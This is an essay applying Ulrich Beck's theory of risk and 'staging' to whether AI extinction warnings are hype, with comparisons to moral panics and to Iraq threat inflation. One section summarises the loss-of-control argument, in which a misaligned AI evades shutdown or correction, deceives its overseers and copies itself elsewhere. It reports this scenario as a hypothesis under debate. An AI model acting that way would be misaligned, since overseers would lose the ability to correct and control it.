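# Ulrich Beck on staged catastrophe and the charge that AI extinction warnings are hype

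## Ulrich Beck's risk society and the dispute over AI extinction warnings

Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) was a German sociologist best known for describing the "risk society", a society that spends more and more of its effort arguing about, preventing and managing dangers it has created. In his later work he added that before a worldwide danger strikes, most people can know it only through images, figures, news reports and official acts. He called presenting danger in this way *staging*. His examples were reactors, pollution, mad cow disease, terrorism and the climate. He died years before the public began to argue about whether artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity.

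The dispute over AI extinction warnings resembles the problem Beck worked on. Since a joint statement in 2023, well-known AI researchers and heads of AI companies have publicly warned that the technology could kill everyone. Some critics answer that the warnings are a sales pitch, others that they distract from harm AI is doing now. Nobody can settle the matter by pointing to the catastrophe, because it has not happened and may never happen.

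### From *Risk Society* to *World at Risk*

Beck grew up in Hanover, where his family had fled from Stolp in Pomerania (now Słupsk, Poland) at the end of the Second World War. According to Rasborg's *Ulrich Beck* (2021), Beck gave up a law degree after one semester, turned to sociology in Munich, and held chairs in Münster and Bamberg before returning to Munich as professor in 1992. From 1997 he was also a visiting professor at the London School of Economics. His early research was on work and the professions. He was still running a large project on climate change when he died of a heart attack on New Year's Day 2015.

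*Risk Society* came out in German in 1986, shortly after the Chernobyl reactor accident, and sold some 60,000 copies within five years. Burgess, Wardman and Mythen, in *Considering Risk*, call this unprecedented for a work of social science that is not a textbook. They also wonder how many buyers expected a racy account of looming disaster and found a dense study of work, relationships, class and politics. In the first chapter, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, Beck (1986) argued that industrial societies had long fought over who gets the wealth, and that rich countries were now also fighting over who bears the hazards of producing it. He thought West Germany had begun this transition by the early 1970s at the latest but was not yet a risk society.

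During the 1990s Beck widened the theory to a "world risk society", and he updated it in *World at Risk* (German 2007, English 2009). By then, according to the publisher's summary of Beck (2009), terrorism had moved to a global arena, financial crises had spread across the world, and politicians had been forced to accept that climate change was more than idle speculation. The 1986 chapter had already argued that people cannot see or smell radiation or traces of pesticide, that such hazards at first exist for them only as knowledge, and that whoever handles the knowledge can therefore dramatize or minimize them. Two decades later Beck made this argument the centre of the theory and titled the new book's introduction "Staging Global Risk".

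Sociologists gave Beck a mixed reception. Many thought that far less had changed than he imagined, and that class still mattered more than he allowed. Burgess and colleagues report that critics also faulted him for never making clear how the objective side of a modern risk relates to the side that society constructs, although he plainly took climate change to be real. This last criticism bears more directly on AI, because anyone who applies Beck's vocabulary to the AI dispute faces the same difficulty. Readers can easily take "socially constructed" to mean "made up".

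### Danger, risk and manufactured uncertainty

In *World at Risk*, a lecture he gave in Seoul in March 2008 under the same title as his book, Beck defined danger as something nature causes and risk as something humans cause. A risk therefore presupposes a decision. An earthquake is a danger, but a reactor on a fault line is a risk because people chose the site and approved the permit. Risk is political because those exposed to it can ask the people who made the decision to justify it. *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* describes even the smallest case of risk as a relation between at least two people, one who decides and another who has to live with the consequences and has little defence against them.

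The line is less clear in practice than in the definition. A hurricane comes from nature, but planning offices decide how high to build the levee and whether to allow houses behind it. Beck's own usage was also inconsistent. He often drew a second contrast, between risk and catastrophe. *Living in the world risk society* (Beck, 2006) calls this the most obvious point about risk: a risk is a catastrophe that people anticipate, and it stops being a risk once it happens. The two contrasts can be combined, so that a risk in Beck's sense is a disaster that people expect to follow from human decisions and that has not happened yet.

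Risk is old, but Beck thought technical progress itself produced a new kind, which he named manufactured uncertainty. Columbus took a risk when he sailed, but it was a personal one, with a note of bravery, and it did not threaten humanity. Beck (2011), in *Living in and coping with world risk society*, used the refrigerator as his example of the new kind. Refrigerators used CFCs, a family of chemicals that made good coolants. In 1974, about 45 years after CFCs were discovered, the chemists Rowland and Molina hypothesized that they were destroying the ozone layer, which would let more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground and cause more cancers. Nobody could have suspected this when engineers first adopted the coolants. The harm came from a product that worked and that millions of people therefore bought, so Beck traced such threats to the successes of modernization rather than to its errors.

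In *World Risk Society and Manufactured Uncertainties*, Beck distinguished manufactured global risks from natural disasters and from the ordinary uncertainties that insurers can price. He argued that these manufactured risks have three characteristics.

The first feature of these risks is that they are not tied to a place. When Beck wrote *Risk Society*, Norway and Sweden had hardly any heavily polluting industry, yet pollution from other countries' factories was killing their forests. Beck also said the risks extend over time, since nuclear waste will outlast the people who produced it. He added that the chains of cause and effect can be so long that nobody can say with confidence who did what, as after a financial crisis.

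They are also incalculable. An insurer can price fire insurance because many houses burn every year and the fires are recorded. During the crisis over BSE ("mad cow disease") in the 1990s, neither British shoppers buying beef nor the ministry had comparable records. Industrial farming appeared to have bred a new disease that scientists did not yet understand. The government repeatedly said British beef was safe and tended to reject the possibility that the disease could affect humans, which it later turned out to do. Beck drew here on the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1937 wrote "We simply do not know" about things whose probability there is no basis for calculating, and distinguished them from things that are merely improbable.

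Evidence is still useful on this view. In the Seoul lecture, Beck granted that science can know the new risks to a degree, though it cannot fully determine them. Other chemists could test Rowland and Molina's hypothesis, for example. Calling a risk "incalculable" means that insurers cannot calculate it from their tables, but some arguments about it can still be better than others.

The last feature of these risks is that money cannot make up for the harm. Burgess and colleagues give antibiotic resistance as an example of a risk that modern societies have made for themselves: doctors have prescribed antibiotics so freely that bacteria increasingly resist them. A hospital can compensate a patient for a botched operation, but no payment makes a drug work again once bacteria have adapted to it. Following the French scholar François Ewald, Beck argued that prevention has to take over where compensation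 fails, and that people end up trying to prevent things whose existence nobody has proved.

### What an extinction warning claims

An extinction warning here means a public claim that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans, or permanently take control of the future from them. Few people who issue such warnings say the outcome is certain, and many give it a rough probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a news report of September 2026, gives several examples. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of the field, has said 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a less specific outcome than extinction, so his figure is not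 directly comparable with the other two.

The report also lists several routes to disaster under the heading "doom". In some, people do the harm, for instance by using AI to design a biological weapon. Loss of control is the route most specific to AI and the one central to the dispute.

The argument behind the warnings is roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning systems that outdo people at nearly every kind of mental work, including planning and persuasion. Engineers train these systems by adjusting a model repeatedly until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing out its aims line by line. Models with different aims can score well, and some of those aims could lead to very different behaviour in conditions that the training did not cover. Researchers call the work of getting the aims right *alignment*, and they do not yet have a reliable method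 for it. A system that has the wrong aim and plans well may try to avoid being switched off or corrected, because either would interfere with that aim. It might deceive its overseers or copy itself elsewhere. People can stop a weak system that behaves like this, but they may not be able to stop one that plans better than they do. Their survival would then depend on whether the system's aims happened to allow it.

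Axios quotes a short version of the argument from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. Without more robust alignment, he said, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and then most people could die. The argument is conditional, like his statement, so someone can reject it by denying that companies will build superintelligence, that its aims would go wrong, or that people would be unable to recover if that happened.

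Whether or not the argument is right, the danger it describes closely fits Beck's marks. A superintelligence that escaped control in one data centre would threaten people everywhere. There is no record of past cases from which to calculate a rate, and Axios notes that people inside a laboratory can use a figure of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Compensation would be impossible because extinction would leave nobody to pay or claim it.

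In the BSE affair, the responsible authorities played down the danger and the public did not believe them. With AI, unusually, some of the loudest warnings come from inside the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A company that warns its product might kill everyone but keeps making it invites the question of what it stands to gain.

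### Three readings of the same warning

People who hear these warnings have made sense of them in three main ways.

- **The marketing charge:** extinction warnings serve to sell AI products, shares or favourable regulation, since a machine that could end the world must be a very powerful machine.
- **The distraction charge:** extinction warnings draw attention, money or law away from the harms that AI already causes.
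- **Legitimate anticipation:** extinction warnings are a reasonable response to a grave harm that has not happened, made on the best evidence available while there is still time to act.

Critics who make either charge often use the word *hype* to mean claims about a technology's power, good or bad, that go beyond the evidence and draw attention or money to the technology.

One person can hold more than one of these views because they answer different questions. The marketing charge is about what the speaker gains, and the distraction charge is about what happens to other problems when the warnings take up attention. Only the third reading commits anyone to a view on whether there is good reason to expect the harm. Many critics make both charges, but an engineer may also believe that the danger is real and that her employer welcomes the publicity. A campaigner for workers' rights may accept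 the danger and still object that it crowds everything else out of parliamentary hearings. Much of the dispute comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to another, as when someone argues that a warning must be false because a company profits from it.

Beck would not have been surprised that some people profit from AI extinction warnings. In 1986 he wrote that every definition of a risk has winners as well as losers, and that for the winners modern risks are "big business". He did not conclude from this that risks such as the damage to forests were unreal.

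He took the same view of staging. Al Gore staged climate change with a slide show. The governments that invaded Iraq in 2003 staged a threat from weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors later found no stockpiles. Both used images and experts to make people feel a threat they could not see for themselves, but only the climate threat was real. If every global risk must be staged before the public can see it, then staging alone cannot show whether a warning about AI is true.

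## Risk as anticipated catastrophe: Beck's argument about staging

In a public lecture at the London School of Economics in February 2006, Beck gave his most compact argument that somebody has to stage every global risk. He began with the objections he expected. Many critics would blame the worries of rich countries on hysteria whipped up by the mass media. On this view, Europeans fret over "luxury risks" while people in Afghanistan or the war-torn regions of Africa live with real ones, and modern societies have largely brought accidents, violence and sickness under control. Beck granted that there was truth in this. He also recalled a British colleague who, a couple of months before the BSE crisis broke out, had detected a "German taste" of security and wealth in the risk society thesis and thought Britain could not afford to be a risk society.

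His main reply was that these critics were counting the wrong thing. Accident and disease statistics record harms that have already happened, whereas a risk is something people expect. From there his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A risk is a catastrophe that people anticipate.
2. Nobody can directly experience something that is only anticipated.
3. A risk can therefore reach people only through images, symbols and media.
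4. When people anticipate a catastrophe they feel they must act, whether or not the world is objectively safer than it used to be.
5. So global risks exist, socially, as staged anticipations.

Beck did not number his steps, and he left implicit the premise that nobody can experience an event before it happens. The word "socially" in the conclusion is a charitable addition. Beck said that without techniques of visualization, symbolic forms and mass media, risks "are nothing at all". Much of the argument over his theory is about whether he was entitled to leave out "socially".

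### How well the steps hold up

Beck's definition of a risk as an anticipated catastrophe may be useful or unhelpful, but it can hardly be false. Engineers and insurers usually define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Beck had refused since 1986 to reduce risk to that product, because he thought even the most sober calculation involves hidden political and moral choices. The two definitions differ when nobody has noticed the hazard. Suppose radon, a radioactive gas, seeps into a family's cellar for years. An engineer would say the family was at risk all along, but in Beck's sense there was no risk until somebody suspected the gas, even though it was damaging their lungs the whole time. This usage is odd, and it limits what his argument can prove, because a conclusion about risks in his sense need not apply to the gas itself.

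The boundary between risk and catastrophe is also less clear than the definition suggests. Beck partly recognized this when he said that after a terrorist attack the risks have "already moved elsewhere", to further attacks, wars or the loss of civil liberties. Climate change is both a risk and a catastrophe, because some of the damage has happened and people expect much more. In *World Risk Society and Ecoglobalism*, the literary scholar Mayer sorted climate novels into stories of anticipation and stories of catastrophe, and found that characters in the stories of anticipation could already notice the first symptoms. Human extinction through AI is still wholly anticipated, but a gradual loss of control over AI systems might be harder to classify.

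Beck tended to conflate the fact that nobody can experience a future event with his older point that people cannot perceive some hazards, such as radiation, even when they are present. But people can sometimes see a disaster coming without the media, as villagers do when they watch a river rise. In his Seoul lecture, Beck used the Australian election of late 2007 to show how a future catastrophe can move voters. He said that few of them could have experienced the effects of climate change directly, so everything they knew about it came from scientists, politicians and the media. This is a bit too strong. Australia was in the middle of a long drought, which farmers could see for themselves, but they needed other people to explain its connection to carbon dioxide. Similarly, anyone can catch a chatbot in a falsehood, but it takes a long argument to get from there to the conclusion that AI could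 cause human extinction.

Whether risks reach people only through images, symbols and media depends on how broadly those words are used, and Beck used them very broadly. In a passage that Mayer quotes, he lists religious pictures of the cosmos, literature and the calculation of probabilities together as ways in which people have filled in an uncertain future. If an actuary's table counts as a medium, the claim is hard to dispute, because almost anything that conveys news of a future event would count too. If the words cover only television, film and the press, the claim is false, since chemists could learn about the threat to the ozone layer from a scientific journal.

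Beck's wide meaning of "staging" groups together a disaster film, a climate model and a signed warning from scientists, even though they give an audience very different grounds for belief. Other researchers can examine a model's equations and run it again with different assumptions, but they cannot check a film in any comparable way. Anyone judging a staged risk therefore has to ask what the staging consisted of.

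Beck called it irrelevant whether the world is objectively safer, because people who anticipate disaster will feel a "compulsion to act". This is plausible as a claim about how people behave, but it would be absurd as a claim about how they ought to behave, because the size of a danger is an excellent reason for doing more or less about it, and Beck offered no argument for ignoring it. Even as a claim about behaviour, "compulsion" is too strong. Earlier in the same lecture, he listed three possible responses to omnipresent risk: denial, apathy and transformation. The first two involve doing little or nothing. Mayer notes that politicians and publics in most countries accept that climate change is a danger but have still responded inadequately, partly because they fear the economic cost. Expecting a catastrophe makes action more likely, but whether anything happens also depends on what Beck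 called the relations of definition, which include who has the power to say what counts as a risk and who must pay for it.

The argument works with these corrections, as long as its conclusion keeps the word "socially". People can debate, regulate or insure against a future disaster only if somebody has presented it to them.

### A foiled plot, a withdrawn loan and a televised attack

Beck opened *World at Risk* with cases in which people changed their behavior because of events that had not happened. In the summer of 2006, British police arrested a group of men who were planning to use liquid explosives to blow up several passenger aircraft flying from Heathrow to the United States. On 6 November, the European Union began to restrict the liquids that passengers could take into the cabin. Beck observed that millions of people accepted the restriction without protest because the threat had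 lodged in their minds. The restriction was still in force when he died more than eight years later.

The case fits Beck's claim about anticipation and action very well, but he read a lot into the passengers' silence, because people who wanted to fly had to hand over their shampoo whether or not they believed in the threat. Officials made the danger present to the public through rules, queues and plastic bags, but they did not invent it. There was a lot of evidence of a real plot, and a London jury later convicted three of the plotters of conspiring to blow up airliners.

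Beck also gives the example of the Belene nuclear power station in Bulgaria. Urgewald, a small environmental group from Westphalia, campaigned against the project with partners across Europe and protested outside Deutsche Bank. The press covered the protests, and Deutsche Bank and HypoVereinsbank then withdrew their financing from the project, which was worth billions. They cited "high reputation risk" and said the decision had nothing to do with an assessment of the project itself, even from an environmental point of view.

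If the banks were telling the truth, they withdrew because they anticipated bad publicity from the campaigners, who had staged the prospect of a nuclear accident. Belene therefore shows that staging can move a great deal of money even when the people who control it have formed no opinion about the danger. The banks' withdrawal did not settle whether the plant would have been safe, which was a question for engineers and geologists. Similarly, an AI company might change its plans because customers are frightened, whatever its own staff think of the danger.

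The television images of 11 September 2001 work differently again, because they showed a catastrophe that had already happened and had killed thousands of people. For viewers elsewhere, the fireball exploded "in every living room in the world", as Beck put it in Seoul, and they watched the collapse of the belief that the greatest military power on earth was invulnerable. After seeing the pictures, viewers took it for granted that such an attack, however improbable it seemed, could happen again anywhere. The risk, in Beck's sense, was this anticipated next attack, which the footage staged.

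In his 2009 article on critical theory, Beck called a sudden change of this kind a "conversion effect". He wrote that North Americans had until then been agnostic about risk in general and had exported optimism to the rest of the world, but that they became exporters of pessimism about terrorism. Al-Qaeda was hardly more dangerous on 12 September than on the 10th, but people's expectations had changed overnight. They may have underestimated the danger before the attacks and overestimated it afterwards.

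Pictures can also give people strong feelings and very little understanding. Beck discussed a version of this objection from the media scholar Kevin Robins, who argued after the Gulf War that television exposes viewers to harsh realities while screening out their harshness, so that they get the sensation without the responsibility. Beck partly agreed, but he thought Robins had missed how the same images make distant events feel close and press people to take a moral position on the suffering of strangers. Both effects seem real, but neither helps a viewer judge how likely the next attack is.

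People who warn that AI could cause human extinction have no comparable footage, because such an event has never happened. They have to rely on arguments, estimates and smaller incidents, and their audience must judge whether those incidents are any guide to the larger event.

### Staging, deliberate production and self-refuting prophecy

By "staging", Beck meant that a future catastrophe becomes present only when people imagine it and put it before others, often because they hope to prevent it. In the introduction to *World at Risk*, he denied that he was using the word in its colloquial sense, for a deliberate falsification of reality that exaggerates unreal risks.

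A year after the German edition appeared, Beck told an audience in Seoul that staging was "the deliberate production of the real possibility of the global terrorist threat". He was talking about terrorism, where someone does set out to produce a threat. The hijackers wanted people everywhere to believe that another attack was possible, and they made it believable by killing thousands of people. They deliberately produced what Beck called a *real* possibility, which is different from falsifying one. The sentence looks like a retraction only when taken out of context. It does not imply that climate scientists or nuclear protesters manufacture the things they warn about.

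Some tension remains. Later in the same lecture, Beck said that the worldwide expectation of terrorist attacks was ultimately "manufactured" in an involuntary interaction between the terrorists and Western media, politics and military power. He urged people to stop seeing the world through al-Qaeda's glasses, since this alone made the terrorists powerful. That advice makes sense only if the expectation had grown larger than the danger behind it. So Beck allowed that people who stage a real hazard can inflate it, partly without meaning to. His denial in the book settles what he means by "staging", but it doesn't guarantee that any particular case is free of exaggeration.

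Beck also argued that when people stage a catastrophe in order to prevent it and they succeed, their diagnosis becomes a "self-refuting prophecy", a prediction that fails because people acted on it. His main example was the climate debate, in which those who predict disaster are trying to prevent it.

The name is slightly misleading. Beck wrote in the same introduction that London, New York and Tokyo could disappear into the sea if the earth warmed by four or five degrees. If governments hold warming well below that and the cities survive, his statement will still have been correct, because it was conditional. Their survival would refute only an unconditional prediction that they will drown. Most serious warnings are conditional, though headlines tend to omit the condition.

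The more troublesome consequence is that a heeded warning is hard to judge afterwards. If people take precautions and no disaster follows, the precautions may have worked, or there may never have been any danger. The outcome hardly favours either explanation, so an observer has to look at other evidence, such as how the harm was supposed to come about and whether the precautions interrupted it. The same problem applies to the liquids rule, which has kept large bottles out of the cabin since 2006. The absence of liquid bombs over the Atlantic does not by itself show how many attacks the rule prevented.

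Extinction warnings make the difficulty worse. If such a warning is right and people ignore it, nobody will be left to concede the point. Anyone able to look back over the record will find only predictions of extinction that have not come true, even if some of them described a grave danger. A long list of failed doomsday predictions is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. By the same logic, people who issue such warnings cannot claim every quiet year as proof that the warnings worked. Near the end of his life, Beck argued in *Emancipatory catastrophism* that talk about bads produces common goods, but a warning can be useful in this way and still be false.

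### Two ways of reading Beck

Readers can take the staging argument in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, a hazard already exists, and staging makes it visible to people who could not otherwise perceive it. In the strong sense, there is no risk until someone stages it. Beck wrote sentences that support both readings, sometimes within a page of each other.

Beck stated the weak reading most clearly in Seoul: "The virtuality of climate change does not mean it is untrue or inconsequential." He called climate change virtual because the catastrophe was still to come and voters knew about it only at second hand. He also said in 2006 that a government which refuses to acknowledge the danger of a climate catastrophe makes that catastrophe more likely. This would make no sense if the danger existed only in its representations, because refusing to represent it would then remove it.

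Beck ridiculed the idea that silence about a risk removes it. He attributed this idea to the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described modern society as a set of separate systems, such as the economy, law and science, each of which can deal with a problem only in its own terms. By Beck's account, Luhmann concluded that what society cannot control is not real for it, and that the protesters who keep talking about environmental threats are the true source of danger. Beck summed up this position in the slogan "Silence decontaminates!" and accused Luhmann of making the reality of global risks disappear.

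The SARS outbreak, which Beck discussed in Seoul, shows how silence about a risk can backfire. The Chinese government at first played down and concealed the new disease to preserve social order, but the virus kept infecting people. The attempted cover-up eventually caused alarm around the world, and the authorities had to accept the involvement of international health organizations.

Beck states a strong version of his argument when he says that without images and media, risks are nothing at all. In the 2009 article he added that there is "no ontology of risk" and that risks do not exist independently, as things do. A little later he wrote of overcoming the difference between reality and representation, and claimed that the distinction between real risks and the perception of risk becomes blurred. On this view, who believes in a risk, and why, matters more than experts' elaborate probability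 scenarios. Mayer quotes him as saying that staging starts a "social production and construction of reality", and takes him to mean that risks need to be represented and communicated before they become real.

Some of these sentences are milder in context. Right after denying that risks exist like things, Beck called them conflicts, which fits his view of risk as a relation between people. A debt does not exist like a thing either, but a debtor can lose his house over it. Similarly, a risk can consist of relations between people and still involve a physical hazard that exists whatever they believe. The phrase about overcoming the difference between reality and representation is harder to defend, and Beck seems to have overstated his case there.

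### The realist objection

A realist will answer that hazards exist whether or not anyone anticipates them. An asteroid that no astronomer has spotted can still destroy a city. If Beck thinks there is no risk in such a case, he is either using the word in a private sense or saying something false. The strong reading also leaves no room for mistaken fears, which are common. Beck himself complained in both lectures that societies anticipate "the wrong kind of risk". To call an anticipation wrong, he has to compare it with something other than another anticipation, which the strong reading does not allow. Applied to AI, that reading would mean that those who expect extinction and those who do not each have a risk of their own, and that neither side could be mistaken.

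This sharpens the complaint that Burgess and colleagues reported about the objective and constructed sides of risk. Beck's best reply is to distinguish the hazard, which is the possibility of harm, from the risk, which is the public fact that people anticipate the harm and argue about who should prevent it. The undiscovered asteroid is a hazard but not a risk. Without media, a risk is nothing at all in the sense that no parliament debates it and no one pays to avert it. An anticipation is wrong when it does not match the hazard, and scientists can investigate the hazard, although they too must rely on instruments and models.

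The reply works, but it makes the theory less exciting, because few people ever doubted that a public has to hear about a danger before it can respond. The theory is more than a truism because anticipation can also change the hazard itself, though how much it does so varies greatly. Beck pointed towards this when he contrasted types of global risk. The physical effects of environmental and technological risks, he wrote, first acquire social relevance "from outside". Financial risks directly affect something social, the trust that debtors can pay. If enough depositors believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it may fail for that reason. Terrorism lies somewhere between the two. A bomb kills people regardless of what they believe about it, but attackers also want to spread fear, and they partly fail if their audience refuses to be terrified.

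AI mostly belongs with reactors and greenhouse gases. Whether a superintelligent system would resist being switched off depends on how engineers trained it and on the controls around it, not on whether the public believes it would. But public belief might affect whether anybody builds such a system. People who expect immensely powerful AI may demand limits on it, while investors with the same expectation may invest heavily in it. The strong reading is therefore true only in a limited sense, because warnings can help make the danger they describe larger or smaller but cannot create it by themselves.

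In *Enforced Cosmopolitanization and the Staging of Risks*, the geographer Egner applied Beck's vocabulary to his own work. She described the "risk society" as itself a "staging of reality" and pointed out that scientists help construct the social world they describe. This seems fair, since Beck also chose examples and wrote vividly about them for a large audience. He was uneasy about this, and ended the Seoul lecture by asking whether a sociologist who so emphasizes the anticipation of terrorist attacks helps feed the dark imagination that terrorists depend on. Critics of AI companies also stage a risk when they present the extinction warnings as a threat to democracy or to workers.

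### Hysteria and business

Beck admitted that his account makes it hard to tell a reasonable fear from an unreasonable one. Staging acts on people's expectations and is meant to create them. He said in Seoul that this was blurring the boundary between justified concern and hysteria. A person with good grounds for expecting an attack and a person whose fear comes only from watching television may be equally afraid, so an observer cannot tell them apart by their fear alone.

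Beck had reached the same conclusion with a different argument in the London lecture. He argued that because nobody can calculate the new global risks from past experience, people also have to consider improbable scenarios, adding imagination, suspicion, fiction and fear to what they know. He quoted François Ewald, who held that precaution requires people to imagine the worst before they act, as if a malicious demon had slipped some terrible consequence into an innocent undertaking. Ewald's rule has no obvious stopping point, because people can always imagine a worse scenario.

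Beck thought politicians were especially exposed to this because they are punished much more for failing to act than for overreacting. A minister who ignores a warning that turns out to be correct may lose office. If he overreacts, the burden is often spread thinly over millions of people, as it was with the liquids rule. The same incentives can push governments into staging safety by promising security they cannot deliver. Beck expected a "diabolical power game" with the hysteria of not knowing, and he told the London audience that he did not even dare to think about deliberate attempts to exploit it. In Seoul he added a harm that can occur whether or not the feared disaster is real: people who watch only for health and financial catastrophes can miss the damage that the response does to civil liberties.

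Beck also admitted, in the introduction to *World at Risk*, that people sometimes suppress the fact that they cannot know what will happen, and sometimes turn it into a horror scenario that is "great for business" and for playing power games. Ignorance can therefore be useful to people selling reassurance as well as alarm. At the time, some people were proposing new nuclear power stations as an answer to climate change, which meant fighting one incalculable threat with another. Beck warned that people in such disputes are tempted to dwell on the dangers they want to avoid and to play down the uncertainties of their own preferred solution.

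Beck also noticed that whole sectors of the economy had changed sides on climate change and were competing in the new markets for renewable energy and environmental technology. In January 2007 executives of American companies called on President George W. Bush to support state regulation of the climate on a global scale. Companies with green technology to sell were among the winners Beck had written about in 1986.

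## Moral panic, threat inflation, false alarm and averted disaster

The executives who lobbied Bush in 2007 stood to gain from a warning that climate scientists had good grounds for. Other people have used alarms with much weaker grounds to get money, votes or wars. Moral panics, inflated threats and false alarms are different mistakes, though people often use the terms interchangeably to dismiss a warning they suspect is overblown. At the time, any of the three can look much like a warning that is about to prevent a real disaster.

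### Mods and Rockers

On Easter Sunday 1964 teenagers caused trouble in the Essex resort of Clacton-on-Sea. Turner (2024) recalls that the press reported an invasion by 1,000 "fighting, drinking, roaring, rampaging teenagers on scooters and motor-cycles". By the Whitsun weekend in May reporters had identified two tribes, Mods and Rockers, and fights in other resorts produced headlines such as "Beach Terror". KentOnline's *When Mods and Rockers clashed on the beach and streets of Margate* quotes a Margate magistrate who called the young men before him "petty little sawdust Caesars". The *Daily Express* described blood smeared across the seaside. But the 76 people whom police arrested in Brighton typically faced charges of obstructing the police or using threatening behaviour, according to The Conversation's *Lure of the mods remains strong 50 years on*.

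*Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, by the sociologist Stanley Cohen (1972), made the episode the standard example of a moral panic. In Cohen's definition, which Garland (2008) quotes in full in *On the concept of moral panic*, a condition, episode, person or group comes to be seen as "a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media present it in a stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians rally to defend moral standards, and recognized experts announce their diagnoses and solutions. People find ways of coping, or fall back on old ones, and then the trouble disappears, goes underground or gets worse. A panic may survive only in folklore, or it may change the law. Cohen called the people cast as the threat *folk devils*.

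Two later sociologists, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, listed five marks of a moral panic: concern, hostility towards the culprits, broad agreement that they are dangerous, a reaction out of proportion to the harm, and volatility. Garland thinks this list leaves out the moral part, which is that alarmed people treat the misconduct as a symptom of something larger, usually a threat to a way of life they value. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, quotes Cohen's remark that adults alarmed by young people in the 1960s were responding "as much to what they stood for as what they did".

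Many people gained from the story. It sold newspapers, and Garland thinks the media are typically the main drivers and beneficiaries of such episodes. According to the Open University's *Media and moral panics*, it also let magistrates defend the public with tough sentences and gave senior police officers an argument for more resources. Parliament toughened a drugs law it was already passing and introduced another law, on criminal damage, in direct response. Critcher reports Cohen's view that these measures were as much ritual as remedy.

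The list of charges shows fairly clearly that newspapers exaggerated the violence. It is harder to know whether the publicity made things worse. According to the Open University course, Mods and Rockers tried to live up to their new reputation, but Critcher notes that such effects turned out to be hard to prove.

Cohen later stressed that calling something a moral panic does not imply that nothing happened. A British panic over violent videos, for example, followed a real murder. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler, James Bulger, near Liverpool. The trial judge suggested that violent videos might be part of the explanation, newspapers fixed on one horror film, and a chain of video shops burned its copies. Four months later a police inspector revealed that checks on the families' homes and rental lists had found no film like it.

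People who call something a moral panic can also be wrong. Garland describes how Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown, set out to show that child pornography was rare on the internet. He found a great deal of it, much of it worse than he had imagined, and in 2001 he was trying to raise public concern himself. In the 1970s, many criminologists used talk of moral panics to dismiss the idea that crime was rising, even as recorded crime went up. Jock Young, possibly the first writer to use the phrase in print, was among those who later objected to this dismissal.

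### Ungar's contrast with the risk society

Cohen's model of moral panic fits reactors and greenhouse gases rather badly, since there is no group, such as a teenage gang, to blame for them. Sheldon Ungar argued in *Moral panic versus the risk society* (2001) that the alarms Beck wrote about follow a different pattern. Cavanagh sets out Ungar's argument in *Taxonomies of anxiety* (2007) in order to test it.

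Ungar's first contrast is who starts the alarm. In a moral panic, powerful people define the problem and then persuade everyone else to worry about it. Alarms about risk come more often from the grass roots, and powerful people are among the accused, as in the controversy over nuclear power. His second contrast is who gets the blame. In a moral panic, the blame falls on a folk devil. In a dispute over risk, institutions and individuals pass it to one another, a process Ungar called "roulette dynamics", until it lands on the routine practices of large, faceless organizations.

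Ungar drew both contrasts too sharply. Garland thinks that even the panic over Clacton was spontaneous and driven by local people's anxieties, so Cohen's own example may have started near the bottom. Cavanagh studied British fears about the internet between 1995 and 2000 and found both patterns at once. There was an obvious folk devil, the paedophile in the chatroom, but newspapers directed much of their anger at service providers, pornographers and governments that had failed to regulate them. Journalists raised the first alarms, police and ministers then took over, and pressure groups joined later, some working with the tabloids. The sociologist Sean Hier replied to Ungar in 2003 that the two kinds of alarm were converging and that a risk society would probably produce more moral panics. It is still useful to ask who started an alarm and whom it blames, but the answers will not divide alarms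 neatly into two kinds.

Ungar also argued, more boldly, that it makes no sense to call alarm about a risk disproportionate, because a risk always lies in the future and nobody can check it against the facts. That doesn't follow, because anyone with access to the evidence available when a warning was made can check whether the warning went beyond it. A forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain when her weather map supports 30% has exaggerated, whether or not it rains.

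### Iraq and threat inflation

Threat inflation means presenting a threat as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence warrants, usually to win support for a policy. It need not involve lying, since a minister may sincerely believe in the threat and still claim to know more about it than he does.

The usual modern example is the Iraq war, which the United States and Britain began in March 2003. In his London lecture, Beck called it the latest and most striking case of conflict over unknown dangers. He said its supporters fought it at least partly "to prevent what we cannot know", which was whether terrorists would get chemical and nuclear weapons. He added that doing nothing also rested on ignorance and was "equally high risk", because terrorists could acquire such weapons while governments waited for proof.

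Beck was right that nobody could check what terrorists would do. But the case for war also depended on whether Iraq had the weapons, and people could investigate that. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and by the following March they had found no stockpiles and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Their work was reducing the uncertainty about the weapons every week, so the two options did not rest on equal ignorance.

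Suspicion of Iraq was reasonable. Saddam Hussein's forces had used poison gas against Iranian troops and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s, and his government had concealed a biological weapons programme from earlier inspectors. Most Western intelligence services believed that he was still hiding something. But much of their evidence was old or indirect, and specialists disagreed about it. American officials said that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, while experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were for ordinary rockets. The public heard little of this doubt. In August 2002 Vice-President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction.

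The alarm was useful to politicians who had wanted for years to remove Saddam, and to Iraqi exiles who hoped to govern in his place and who put defectors in touch with journalists and officials. Contractors later earned billions of dollars from the occupation. Beck pointed out that governments can also use the language of peace and human rights while pursuing national power. He called this "fake cosmopolitanism" and gave the Iraq war as the most recent example.

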